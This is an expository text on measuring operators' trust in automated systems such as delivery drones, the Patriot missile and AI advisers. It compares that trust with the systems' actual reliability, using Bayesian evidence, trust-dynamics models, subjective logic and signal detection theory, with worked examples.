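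| Weight of the old record | Combined successes and failures | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 and 2 | 94.2% |
| 0.1 | 147 and 3 | 97.4% |
| 0.5 | 543 and 7 | 98.6% |
| 1 | 1,038 and 12 | 98.8% |

Even with a weight of 0.1, the old landings count for twice as much as the new ones, because there were so many more of them. The analyst should therefore choose the weight before seeing the new results, based on how much the software changed. It also helps to check whether the two records are consistent. If the new version still failed on 1% of landings, it would fail two or more times in 50 landings about 9% of the time. This gives some reason to suspect that the update made the drone worse, but does not prove it.

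If a system changes gradually, it may make sense to give older results less weight. Suppose the company halves the weight of each landing every six months and makes 400 landings a month. However long it keeps records, their total weight will never exceed that of about 3,700 new landings. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate could then never fall below about one in 1,200. Faster discounting reveals changes sooner but makes very low failure rates impossible to demonstrate.

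Conservative Bayesian inference uses the assessor's belief about the change in conditions instead of a chosen weight for the earlier evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, partly because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. With this belief, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones, a weight of 0.12. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

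When the safety target is very strict, small doubts can add many miles to the driving required. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers there, and then moves to another. An assessor who is certain that the second city is no more dangerous needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs 19 million more, and one who is 80% sure needs 170 million. The last figure is larger than the 69 million required in the first city because the assessor began with a strong belief about the car's safety there, but has only a weaker belief that the second city is no worse.

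### How a good record fed overtrust in the Patriot

The trust that contributed to the Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 dated back to at least the 1991 Gulf War. Razin and Alexander recount that the Patriot reportedly succeeded against most of the Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged in that war. It also failed to engage a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia, and it reportedly had repeated close calls with friendly aircraft. The Army and the system's main contractor praised it anyway, although an unpublished report had predicted further trouble.

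The record from 2003 can look excellent or alarming, depending on what the analyst divides by what:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Missiles intercepted ÷ missiles engaged | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Missiles intercepted ÷ missiles launched | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| Friendly aircraft shot down ÷ all engagements | 2 of 11 (18%) |

The Army emphasized the first figure, but *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003) reports a critic's objection that the Army's own study documented 23 Iraqi launches. The second figure is too harsh a measure of the Patriot, because at least one of those missiles blew itself up shortly after launch. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, the third figure led the commander of the Army's air and missile defence centre to request an investigation.

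Even the perfect score was weak evidence about missiles. With nine successes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 28%. (The 3 ÷ n shortcut gives 33%, because it is less accurate for so few attempts.)

The Army's earlier tests with aircraft were too few to reveal the danger to friendly planes. Two shootdowns in tens of thousands of friendly flights is a rate of one in 10,000 or less. The Army simulated hundreds of flight paths. If there were 500, each with a one in 10,000 risk of a mistaken engagement, the chance of seeing even one was about 5%, so the tests were likely to find none whether or not the system was safe enough for war.

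Overtrust was one of several causes. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that the Army's chief of air defence artillery, Michael Vane, worried about a "lack of vigilance" among crews and their "unwarranted trust in automation". According to SpaceNews, a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy, but it also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine data from different sensors. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* likewise describes a complex mix of human and machine failures. More sceptical crews would have had the same equipment, but might have used the time they had to question what it showed them.

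### Records of past use

Some records describe what operators did with a system rather than how well it worked. They show how often operators chose the system over an alternative, when they took over from it, and whether they went back to it after a failure. An analyst can use these records to calculate the same delegation and intervention rates as in live observation, but also risks mistaking habit or workload for trust, as in live observation.

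Records of how often operators choose to use a system describe their trust in it rather than its trustworthiness, because operators base their choices on what they have seen and heard, which may be a poor guide to the system. Suppose two depots use the same model of drone, which fails on 1% of landings. Operators at the first depot happen to see a crash in the first week and use the drone for 40% of their deliveries. Operators at the second see no crash for months and use it for 90%. The drone is equally trustworthy at both depots, so the difference in use reflects the operators' experiences.

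Popularity can also spread without new evidence. For *Technology Trust*, Anderson and Mun (2021) informally interviewed a small group of serving and former military personnel who had used equipment that could seriously injure them if it failed. The interviewees considered a technology's reputation within the team at least as important as personal experience, and tended to reject new systems in favour of older ones they trusted. If 20 depots use a drone but 18 of them adopted it on the advice of the other two, the record contains only two independent judgements.

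Anderson and Mun found that records of users' experience often disappear or never exist. They propose a trust score and hypothesize, but have not shown, that it could collect such experience and substitute for it when a system is new. New users might mistake a score built from other people's trust for a measure of how well the system works.

To make past use informative, a company should log each opportunity to use the system, what the alternative was, and which failures the operator already knew about. If experienced supervisors stop using a drone in gusts, analysts have good reason to examine its record in gusts, though only the landings can show whether the supervisors were right. With records of both use and performance for the same period, analysts can also fit models of how operators' trust changes with the system's performance.

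## Calibrating and combining the measures

After a few months, a drone company may have a supervisor's trust ratings and gaze data, along with the drone's near misses, test results and landing record. Combining several measures of one quantity can give a better estimate than any single measure. But the analyst should estimate the supervisor's trust and the drone's trustworthiness separately, never averaging them into one score.

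Averaging a supervisor's expectation with the drone's actual performance can hide misplaced trust. For example, one supervisor expects 90% of landings to be safe from a drone that lands safely 50% of the time. Another expects 50% from a drone that lands safely 90% of the time. The average is 70% in both cases, although the first supervisor badly overtrusts their drone and the second badly undertrusts theirs.

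### Calibrating a measure

Before combining measures of trust, the analyst has to convert them to the same scale, such as a rating from 0 to 100. This means collecting readings and ratings together for a while and working out how the readings correspond to the ratings.

The mapping should start from each person's baseline. Imagine a supervisor who normally watches the camera feed for 30% of each landing and normally gives a trust rating of 70. In the company's data, people's ratings fall by half a point for each percentage point of extra watching. The mapping is then

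estimated rating = usual rating − 0.5 × (watching now − usual watching).

If this supervisor watches the feed for 90% of a gusty landing, the estimate is 70 − 0.5 × (90 − 30) = 40.

To establish a supervisor's usual level of trust, the analyst has to ask the supervisor for at least a few ratings. Someone who always watches for 60% of a landing may be wary or just diligent, and the analyst cannot tell which from gaze alone. A gaze reading adjusted for a personal baseline therefore measures only changes in trust.

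A new supervisor has no reliable baseline yet, but the analyst can estimate one by combining the supervisor's own data with the group average. If the supervisor watches for 60% of the time over five landings and the group average is 40%, the analyst might count the group average as 15 landings, which gives a baseline of (5 × 60 + 15 × 40) ÷ 20 = 45%. The supervisor's own data count for more as landings accumulate. The more supervisors differ from each other, the fewer landings the group average should count for. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) suggests a similar approach for bodily signals, in which a model of a group of drivers is adjusted to each driver.

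A fitted mapping also pulls extreme values toward the average. If a gaze measure correlates at 0.5 with trust ratings, people whose ratings are two standard deviations above average will typically get estimates only half a standard deviation above it (0.5 × 0.5 × 2). The mapping will therefore tend to miss the operators with the highest trust, who may be those the company most needs to find.

Finally, the analyst should test the mapping on new people, checking both how large its errors typically are and whether its stated error is accurate. If only 80% of new people's ratings fall inside its 95% ranges, the stated error is too small, and any calculation that combines gaze with other measures will give gaze too much weight. The company also has to repeat the calibration when it changes the interface, since a larger camera window could change how long people watch without changing their trust.

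### Estimating trust step by step

Trust changes from landing to landing, and every reading contains some error. State estimation handles both problems by treating trust as a hidden quantity, predicting how each event will change it, and correcting the prediction whenever a new reading arrives.

1. **Start with an estimate.** The supervisor's trust is about 70, with a standard deviation of 8.
2. **Predict the change.** The drone fails a landing. In past data, a failure lowered trust by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The prediction is 60. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 8² + 6² = 100, so its standard deviation is 10.
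3. **Take a reading.** The gaze mapping gives 40, with a standard deviation of 20.
4. **Update the estimate.** The analyst moves the prediction part of the way toward the reading:

weight = variance of prediction ÷ (variance of prediction + variance of reading) = 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.2

new estimate = prediction + weight × (reading − prediction) = 60 + 0.2 × (40 − 60) = 56

new variance = (1 − weight) × variance of prediction = 80, a standard deviation of 8.9.

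The gaze reading moves the estimate by only 4 points because the reading is imprecise. If the supervisor then gives a rating of 50, and ratings have a standard deviation of 10, the rating's weight is 80 ÷ (80 + 100) = 0.44. The estimate moves to 53 and its standard deviation falls to 6.7.

Without new readings, the estimate becomes less certain. If each landing adds 36 to the variance, the standard deviation reaches 20 after ten landings, and the estimate is then no more precise than a single gaze reading.

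The update assumes that errors in different readings are independent. The number of glances at the feed and the total time spent watching it come from the same eye tracker, and both rise when a landing is busy. An analyst who treats their errors as independent will get an estimate that looks more precise than it is.

This calculation is a basic Kalman filter, a standard method in engineering. It assumes normally distributed errors, and its estimates can rise above 100. Chen and colleagues' table-clearing robot avoids that problem by keeping a probability for each of seven trust levels. Set-based estimation instead tracks the range of values that the evidence allows. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) applies it to drivers of partly automated cars.

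### Four models of changing trust

*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), which Xu developed with Gregory Dudek for people who supervise a robot and sometimes take over from it. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) proposes a simpler model based on the Beta distribution. *Real-Time Estimation of Drivers' Trust in Automated Driving Systems* (Azevedo-Sa et al., 2021) uses a Kalman filter, and *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman et al., 2025) uses a model that switches between two rules. All four models predict changes in trust from the system's performance, but they use different evidence about the person.

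| Model | Evidence about the person | People in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMo (Xu) | Takeovers, button presses for trust gained or lost, occasional ratings | 21 |
| Beta model (Guo and Yang) | Occasional ratings | 39 |
| Kalman filter (Azevedo-Sa and colleagues) | Gaze, use of the automation, performance on a side task | 80 |
| Switched linear model (Williams and colleagues) | A questionnaire before each session, then button presses for trust gained or lost | 51 |

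In the OPTIMo study, robotics researchers supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and other boundaries. They completed ten sessions of about a minute each and rated their trust after each one. OPTIMo divides the time into short windows and spreads probability over 300 trust levels. In each window, it shifts the probability according to the drone's performance, then lowers it for levels that fit poorly with what the person did. It also accounts for takeovers unrelated to trust, such as steering the drone toward a new target.

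Xu fitted a separate version to each person. For one participant, three seconds of good performance raised trust by 0.0064 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the start of a failure lowered it by 0.0118. At that rate, trust would rise from 0.5 to 1 after almost four minutes of faultless flying.

Xu fitted OPTIMo to each person's first five sessions and used it to predict the ratings in the last five. The typical error was 0.16 with three-second windows and 0.12 with 150-second windows. A version of Lee and Moray's much older model, fitted to everyone's data together, had an error of 0.14, though it used tracking data that a working robot would not normally have. OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only a third of participants, but with five test ratings per person, only a very strong correlation could reach statistical significance.

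**The Beta model.** Guo and Yang calculate trust as

trust = α ÷ (α + β).

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a different fixed amount to β. The arithmetic resembles the Beta estimate of a drone's success rate, but here the amounts describe how strongly a particular person reacts to success and failure.

For someone with α = 30 and β = 10, trust is 75%. If a success adds 2 to α and a failure adds 5 to β, one success raises trust to 76% and one failure lowers it to 67%. Later, when α = 300 and β = 100, the same failure lowers trust only from 75% to 74%. This fits the common finding that trust becomes more stable with experience. If the drone succeeds 90% of the time, this person's trust will eventually settle at (0.9 × 2) ÷ (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) = 78%.

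The model assumes that the system's ability stays constant. If a software update made the drone worse after a long good record, the model would respond very slowly, whereas a real supervisor might lose trust within a day.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from people who supervised four simulated drones through 100 trials and rated their trust after each one. For each person, the model started from the patterns of the other 38 people. It then saw that person's first ten ratings and one rating in every ten after that. Its typical error was 0.072, and more frequent ratings reduced it:

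| Trials between ratings | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.072 |
| 25 | 0.085 |

Asking for a trust rating every two trials instead of every ten reduced the error by only 18%, so an occasional rating may be enough for most people. Some participants' trust fluctuated too much for the model to follow, and they would need more frequent questions. A few others reported very low trust almost throughout.

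In the same test, Lee and Moray's model had an error of 0.101 and OPTIMo 0.139. The test was unfair to OPTIMo because Guo and Yang removed its information about takeovers so that all three models would use the same data. They also did not test the simplest alternative, repeating a person's last rating until the next one arrives. This might have worked well, since most people's trust settled during the experiment.

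Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' method is the closest to the worked update above. Drivers in a simulator did another task while the car drove itself. The filter estimated their trust from where they looked, how much they used the automation and how well they did the other task. All of this can be measured without interrupting the drivers to ask for a rating.

Williams and colleagues had volunteers supervise simulated robots that searched for 30 survivors. Their switched linear model predicts the next trust level from the current one and the robots' recent performance. It uses one rule when performance is better than a benchmark based on the session so far and another when it is worse, so predicted trust can fall faster than it rises.

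The team fitted the model to each person's first full session and tested it on their second. They also tried one model for everyone and one for each of three groups of similar people, which they call ambivalent (59.2%), pessimistic (32.6%) and optimistic (about 8%). The single model for everyone had the largest worst-case error. The models for the pessimistic and optimistic groups had smaller worst-case errors than the individual models. The team attributes this to the individual models fitting quirks of the first session.

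This is weaker support for grouping people than it seems. The percentages match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, so the optimistic group probably had only four members. If each group's figure covers only its own members, a small group tends to have a smaller worst-case error even when its model is no better. The pessimistic group's model also implies that better performance within either rule slightly lowers trust, which is hard to believe and suggests that the model has missed something about these people.

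The errors reported for the Beta model (0.072) and OPTIMo (0.16) are not directly comparable. The Beta model received a new rating every ten trials, while OPTIMo had to predict the last five ratings without seeing any of them. The tasks and participants also differed. A company choosing between models should test them on its own operators and check whether they predict ratings better than simply repeating the last rating.

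All of these models risk circular reasoning. Between ratings, the Beta model calculates trust entirely from the system's performance. An analyst who looks for overtrust by comparing that estimate with the same performance record is mostly comparing the record with itself. If the supervisor has stopped paying attention and missed the last three failures, the model will still lower its estimate of their trust. Takeovers, gaze or a new rating could reveal the mistake.

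### Combining evidence about trustworthiness

Evidence about a drone's trustworthiness can fall short in two ways. There may be too little of it, or there may be plenty and much of it bad. Subjective logic, a method for reasoning with incomplete evidence, keeps these apart by using three numbers that add up to 1. For r good outcomes and s bad ones,

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

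uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2).

With no evidence, uncertainty is 1. The 2 in the formulas is a conventional choice that corresponds to a uniform prior.

For a new drone with 8 safe landings and no failures, belief is 0.80, disbelief is 0 and uncertainty is 0.20. For an older drone with 800 safe landings and 198 failures, belief is also 0.80, but disbelief is 0.198 and uncertainty is only 0.002. The company should test the new drone further and repair or retire the old one.

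When two sources are independent, the analyst can add their evidence together. Subjective logic calls this cumulative fusion.

| Source | Safe landings | Failures | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot log | 18 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Test range | 27 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Both combined | 45 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The combined uncertainty is lower than either source's, as it should be after 48 landings instead of 20 or 28.

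If the second source is a copy of the depot log, adding the two sets of counts gives 36 safe landings and 4 failures. Uncertainty falls from 0.09 to 0.05 even though nobody has observed another landing, and ten copies would reduce it to 0.01. Copies are easy to miss when a vendor's brochure, a consultant's report and a news article all rely on the same trial.

Averaging fusion is meant for sources that depend on each other. It leaves the result unchanged when one source copies another, but it is too cautious when they overlap only in part. Suppose the depot log and the test range's records have 48 entries in total, and 12 landings appear in both. There are 36 different landings, but cumulative fusion would count 48 and averaging fusion would count the equivalent of 24. The best solution is to give every landing an identification number and count it once.

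Second-hand evidence needs another adjustment, called discounting. Suppose the company has a belief of 0.8 that the test range reports its results accurately. In a common version of the method, the company multiplies the range's belief and disbelief by 0.8 and assigns the rest to uncertainty. The belief of 0.90 becomes 0.72, and the uncertainty rises from 0.07 to 0.25. Discounting makes the company less sure about the drone without increasing its disbelief.

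### Comparing actual with required trustworthiness

The amount of evidence needed depends on what could go wrong. 5GAA's *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), a white paper from an industry association for connected cars, therefore calculates two levels. The actual trustworthiness level describes the current evidence, and the required trustworthiness level sets the standard that evidence must meet for a particular use.

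The white paper's main example is a car that receives an emergency braking message from the car ahead. A digital signature can show who sent the message and that nobody altered it, but the sender's sensors may still be wrong. The receiving car therefore combines other evidence, such as whether the sender's computers started up with approved software and how capable its sensors are. It then compares the result with the required level of trust before deciding whether to brake.

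Engineers set the required level during design, using the risk assessments that car makers already carry out. These assessments cover how likely a hazard or attack is and how much harm it could do. The required level consists of a minimum belief, a maximum disbelief and a maximum uncertainty, and each limit applies separately.

For deliveries to a schoolyard, a drone company might require a belief of at least 0.90, a disbelief of at most 0.05 and an uncertainty of at most 0.05. The combined record in the table above meets the limits for belief and uncertainty, but its disbelief of 0.06 is too high. More paperwork about the same landings would not help, so the company would need to find out why three landings failed or collect enough new successes to show that such failures are rarer than they seem.

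The formulas also show how much evidence is needed to reach a limit. With no failures, a belief of 0.95 requires 38 safe landings and a belief of 0.99 requires 198. Even after 198 safe landings with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%, so a belief of 0.99 can be far too weak a standard when a failure could kill someone.

Landings are easy to count, but it is unclear how many "good outcomes" a passed security check is worth. 5GAA allows engineers to give such evidence different weights, so the result depends on their judgement. A belief of 0.9 from weighted security checks does not mean the system works 90% of the time. According to the white paper, a research project has thoroughly validated the method for setting required levels for security, but its use for safety needs further study.

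### How composite scores hide failures

Another way to combine evidence is to score several qualities, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. The total is easy to read, but a good score on one quality can make up for a dangerous score on another.

| Quality | Weight | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing accuracy | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Navigation | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
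| Battery prediction | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Stopping for people | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| **Weighted score** | | **0.90** | **0.88** |

Drone A ranks first, although it stops for only one person in five. The ranking depends on someone's choice of how much weight to give to stopping for people. If that weight were more than about 0.13 of the total, with the other three qualities sharing the rest equally, drone B would rank first.

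A better rule is to set a minimum for every essential quality and reject any drone that misses one. 5GAA's separate limits follow the same principle. A weighted score can then help choose between drones that have passed, as long as the company publishes the separate scores with it. Composite trust scores can also hide problems. For example, a supervisor's high trust in a drone's landings can hide serious doubts about its handling of private data.

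### When measures disagree

Some disagreement is just measurement error. To judge whether a gap is unusually large, the analyst can compare it with

expected spread = √(variance of prediction + variance of reading).

In the worked update, the gaze reading was 20 points below the prediction, which is within the expected spread of √(100 + 400) ≈ 22. If the supervisor had then given a rating of 15 instead of 50, the gap would have been 41 points, about three times the expected spread of 13. A gap that large needs an explanation. The supervisor may have tapped the wrong number or heard about a crash at another depot, and only news of a crash would be a reason to lower the estimate.

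Larger disagreements can arise because the measures capture different aspects of trust. In Xu's study, participants went through the same flights twice. The second time, they took over about as often and pressed the buttons for trust gained and lost in a similar way, but their trust ratings changed noticeably. Xu argues that ratings sum up a person's whole experience, while takeovers and button presses are reactions to the latest event. A supervisor can therefore trust the drone more than last month and still take over in every strong gust.

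An average can also indicate a level of trust that none of the evidence supports. If a drone keeps failing while its supervisor keeps pressing "trust gained", OPTIMo may assign high probability to both low and high trust and little to the levels between. An average near the middle would suggest moderate trust. It is more useful to conclude that the supervisor either has not noticed the failures or is pressing the button without thinking, and asking the supervisor could settle which. Several of Xu's participants did report pressing the buttons by mistake.

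Measures of trustworthiness can conflict as well. Suppose a drone fails 2 of 200 landings on a test range and 20 of 200 in service. The difference is about four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Cumulative fusion would combine the records into a failure rate of 5.5%, which matches neither site, and would halve the uncertainty. Other fusion methods increase the uncertainty when records conflict, which is safer but doesn't explain the conflict. The analyst should keep the two records separate and look for the cause, starting with differences in weather, software version and what each site counts as a failure.

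## Comparing trust with the system's performance

Suppose a supervisor rates their trust in a drone at 5 out of 7, and the drone lands safely 90% of the time. A researcher can't tell from these numbers whether the supervisor trusts the drone too much, because no point on the rating scale corresponds to a 90% success rate.

Any method of converting a trust rating to a percentage is arbitrary. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, while the rescaling used earlier for questionnaire scores gives 67%. Either figure makes the supervisor look too distrustful, but the supervisor may give a 5 to any machine that works well and save the 7 for one that never fails. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) concludes that trust and capability can't be compared directly because they lie on different hidden scales.

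### Asking for an expectation instead

One solution is to ask supervisors for their expectation in the same units as the drone's record, such as "Of the next 100 landings in gusts, how many will be safe?" If 80 of the drone's 100 landings in gusts have been safe, the 95% interval for its success rate is about 71% to 87%. A supervisor who answers 95 is overtrusting the drone, but 100 landings are too few to tell whether one who answers 85 is.

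The analyst should compare trust with performance separately for each condition. In the earlier example, the drone landed safely 99% of the time in calm air and 80% in gusts, so a supervisor who always expected 95% was 4 points too low in calm air and 15 points too high in gusts. Because four in five flights were in calm air, these errors nearly cancel out when averaged. Ignoring their signs gives an average of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 15 = 6.2 points, which better measures how far off the supervisor usually is.

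This supervisor also fails to distinguish between the two conditions. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how much trust changes when a system's capability changes. Here the capability changes by 19 points, but the supervisor's expectation does not change.

An accurate expectation of how a system will perform does not guarantee good decisions about using it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

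### How researchers have compared trust with performance

Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate people's trust in automated systems. Most often, researchers gave a more reliable system to one group and a less reliable one to another, then checked whether the first group reported more trust. Others correlated trust with reliability, often by changing the reliability and checking whether each person's trust changed with it. Both methods work with ordinary trust ratings, but neither can detect overtrust or undertrust.

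An invented example with expectations in per cent shows why:

| System's actual success rate | Supervisor P expects | Supervisor Q expects |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 30% |
| 70% | 92% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% | 70% |
| 90% | 96% | 90% |

Both supervisors trust better systems more, with a correlation of 1 between expectation and performance. Yet P overtrusts every system, by up to 30 points, and Q undertrusts all but the best. P reacts too little to changes in performance and Q reacts too much. Wischnewski and colleagues report the same problem in some studies, where people ranked systems correctly but overtrusted unreliable ones and undertrusted reliable ones.

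A correlation can also hide the effect of a system's history. In one of the reviewed studies, people whose system fell from perfect performance to 80% judged it less reliable than did people whose system had worked 80% of the time throughout.

The remaining method compares what people do with what they should ideally do. Wischnewski and colleagues found it in 18 papers. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images, and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. They earned credit for both speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out how many images participants should delegate, given the aid's reliability. In one condition, delegating 18 images counted as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust.

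This method can show whether people rely on a system too much or too little, but not why. Someone who delegates 18 images may trust the aid or may want less work. The method also requires a choice that the operator can make repeatedly. A passenger in a self-driving car has few such choices, so an observer would have little evidence of trust except takeovers.

Trust ratings and behaviour are poor substitutes for each other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so their answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in their behaviour.

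### Two operators with the same acceptance rate

Suppose a drone proposes 200 landing spots, of which 180 are safe and 20 are unsafe. Two operators each accept 190 of the 200.

| | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | All proposals accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 180 of 180 (100%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Operator B | 170 of 180 (94%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |

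A and B have the same agreement rate, which is often the only figure logged. But A rejects half of the drone's errors, while B rejects none. B also rejects ten good spots, and so makes fewer correct decisions than the 180 made by someone who accepts every proposal.

With only 20 wrong proposals, these rates are imprecise. The 95% interval for A's acceptance of wrong proposals runs from 30% to 70%. B missed every error, but someone who rejected ten proposals at random would have a 34% chance of doing the same, so this is weak evidence that B tends to reject correct proposals. The data show that A can recognize some bad spots but give no evidence that B can.

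### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates how well an operator tells right proposals from wrong ones (sensitivity) from how ready they are to accept proposals in general (bias). In the standard model, each proposal looks more or less convincing to the operator, and right proposals look more convincing on average. The operator accepts every proposal that looks better than some cutoff. If H is the share of right proposals accepted and F is the share of wrong ones accepted, then

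sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], as for alarms.

A sensitivity of 0 means the operator accepts right and wrong proposals at the same rate. A negative bias means the operator tends to accept proposals, and a positive bias means the operator tends to reject them.

Shares of 0% or 100% would make the formulas give infinite values, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total. For operator A, H becomes 180.5 ÷ 181 and F becomes 10.5 ÷ 21. The table adds operator C, who rejects all 20 wrong proposals but also 40 right ones.

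| | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 180 of 180 | 10 of 20 | 2.77 | −1.39 |
| Operator B | 170 of 180 | 20 of 20 | −0.41 | −1.78 |
| Operator C | 140 of 180 | 0 of 20 | 2.74 | 0.61 |

A and C are almost equally good at telling right proposals from wrong ones, but A accepts 95% of proposals and C only 70%, because C needs a proposal to be more convincing before accepting it. B also accepts 95% but is much worse than A at telling right proposals from wrong ones. The company could ask A or C to be more or less cautious, but asking B to be more cautious would mostly make B reject more good spots, so B needs training or better information.

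A stronger bias towards following advice can look like better judgement, because when most advice is right, following more of it raises the overall score. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, so there is no good evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

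### When some errors cost more than others

Operator A makes 190 correct decisions and operator C makes 160, but C may still be the better supervisor, because accepting a wrong spot could injure someone, while refusing a good one only delays a parcel.

Let w be the cost of accepting a wrong proposal and r the cost of refusing a right one. If an operator thinks a proposal has probability p of being right, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × w and refusing it has an expected cost of p × r. The operator should accept if

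p > w ÷ (w + r).

With equal costs, any proposal that is more likely right than wrong is worth accepting. If accepting a wrong one is 20 times as costly, the operator should be more than 95% sure. This table gives the total cost of the 200 decisions, counting each refusal of a good spot as 1:

| | Equal costs | Wrong acceptance costs 4 | Wrong acceptance costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 10 | 40 | 200 |
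| Operator B | 30 | 90 | 410 |
| Operator C | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Accept everything | 20 | 80 | 400 |
| Refuse everything | 180 | 180 | 180 |

A does best when a wrong acceptance and a wrong refusal cost the same, ties with C when a wrong acceptance costs four times as much, and falls far behind when it costs 20 times as much. In that last case, the company would lose less by refusing every proposal than by leaving the decisions to A.

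Signal detection theory also gives the ideal bias:

ideal c = ln[(share of wrong proposals × w) ÷ (share of right proposals × r)] ÷ d′.

For an operator with a sensitivity of 2.75, the best bias is about −0.8 when both kinds of error are equally harmful, and +0.3 when a wrong acceptance is 20 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. A's bias of −1.39 is a little too accepting even for an empty field, and much too accepting for a playground. The danger of overreliance can depend on where the drone is used, even when its accuracy stays the same.

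The analyst should decide how much weight to give each harm before looking at anyone's results. People may reasonably disagree about the weights, since the company pays for a late parcel while a bystander bears most of the harm from a crash.

### Whether the system changed the operator's mind

An acceptance table does not show what the operators would have done without the drone. Operator A may have chosen most of the 180 good spots independently. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for a decision before they see the advice and again afterwards. They count only cases in which following or ignoring the advice makes a difference:

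relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong.

Both measures range from 0 to 1. Low relative AI reliance means people ignore advice that would have corrected them, and low relative self-reliance means they abandon good decisions because of bad advice. Cases where the person and the system make the same mistake count towards neither measure, because the advice only matched what the person already thought.

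Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, saw an AI system's verdict on each and could then change their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the system was right on exactly half. One group also saw which words had influenced the verdict.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
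|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust rating (out of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Explanations raised relative AI reliance, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05). Trust ratings hardly differed, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in behaviour.

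Without explanations, people switched to the system's answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% (100% − 71.9%) when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but a simpler interpretation is that people were reluctant to switch whatever the advice, and showed almost no ability to tell good from bad. With explanations, the rates were 38.9% and 30.5%. The gap grew from 1.5 points to 8.4, which is a weak sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, but the growth could still be chance.

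People who reported more trust were more likely to accept both right advice that contradicted them and wrong advice. In signal detection terms, trust seems to have acted as a bias towards accepting.

Participants may have switched so rarely partly because people are reluctant to abandon a first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting people's first decisions from the answers of others who worked without advice, but this is also only an approximation.

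### How much to rely, and when

A measure based on statistical decision theory separates relying on a system the wrong amount from relying on it at the wrong times. It defines reliance as the probability that the operator follows the system when the two disagree. The analyst then compares three scores:

1. **Actual score:** what the operator achieved.
2. **Best score at the same reliance:** what an ideal decision-maker would achieve by following the system equally often but choosing the best occasions.
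3. **Best possible score:** what an ideal decision-maker would achieve with the same information and a free choice of how often to follow the system.

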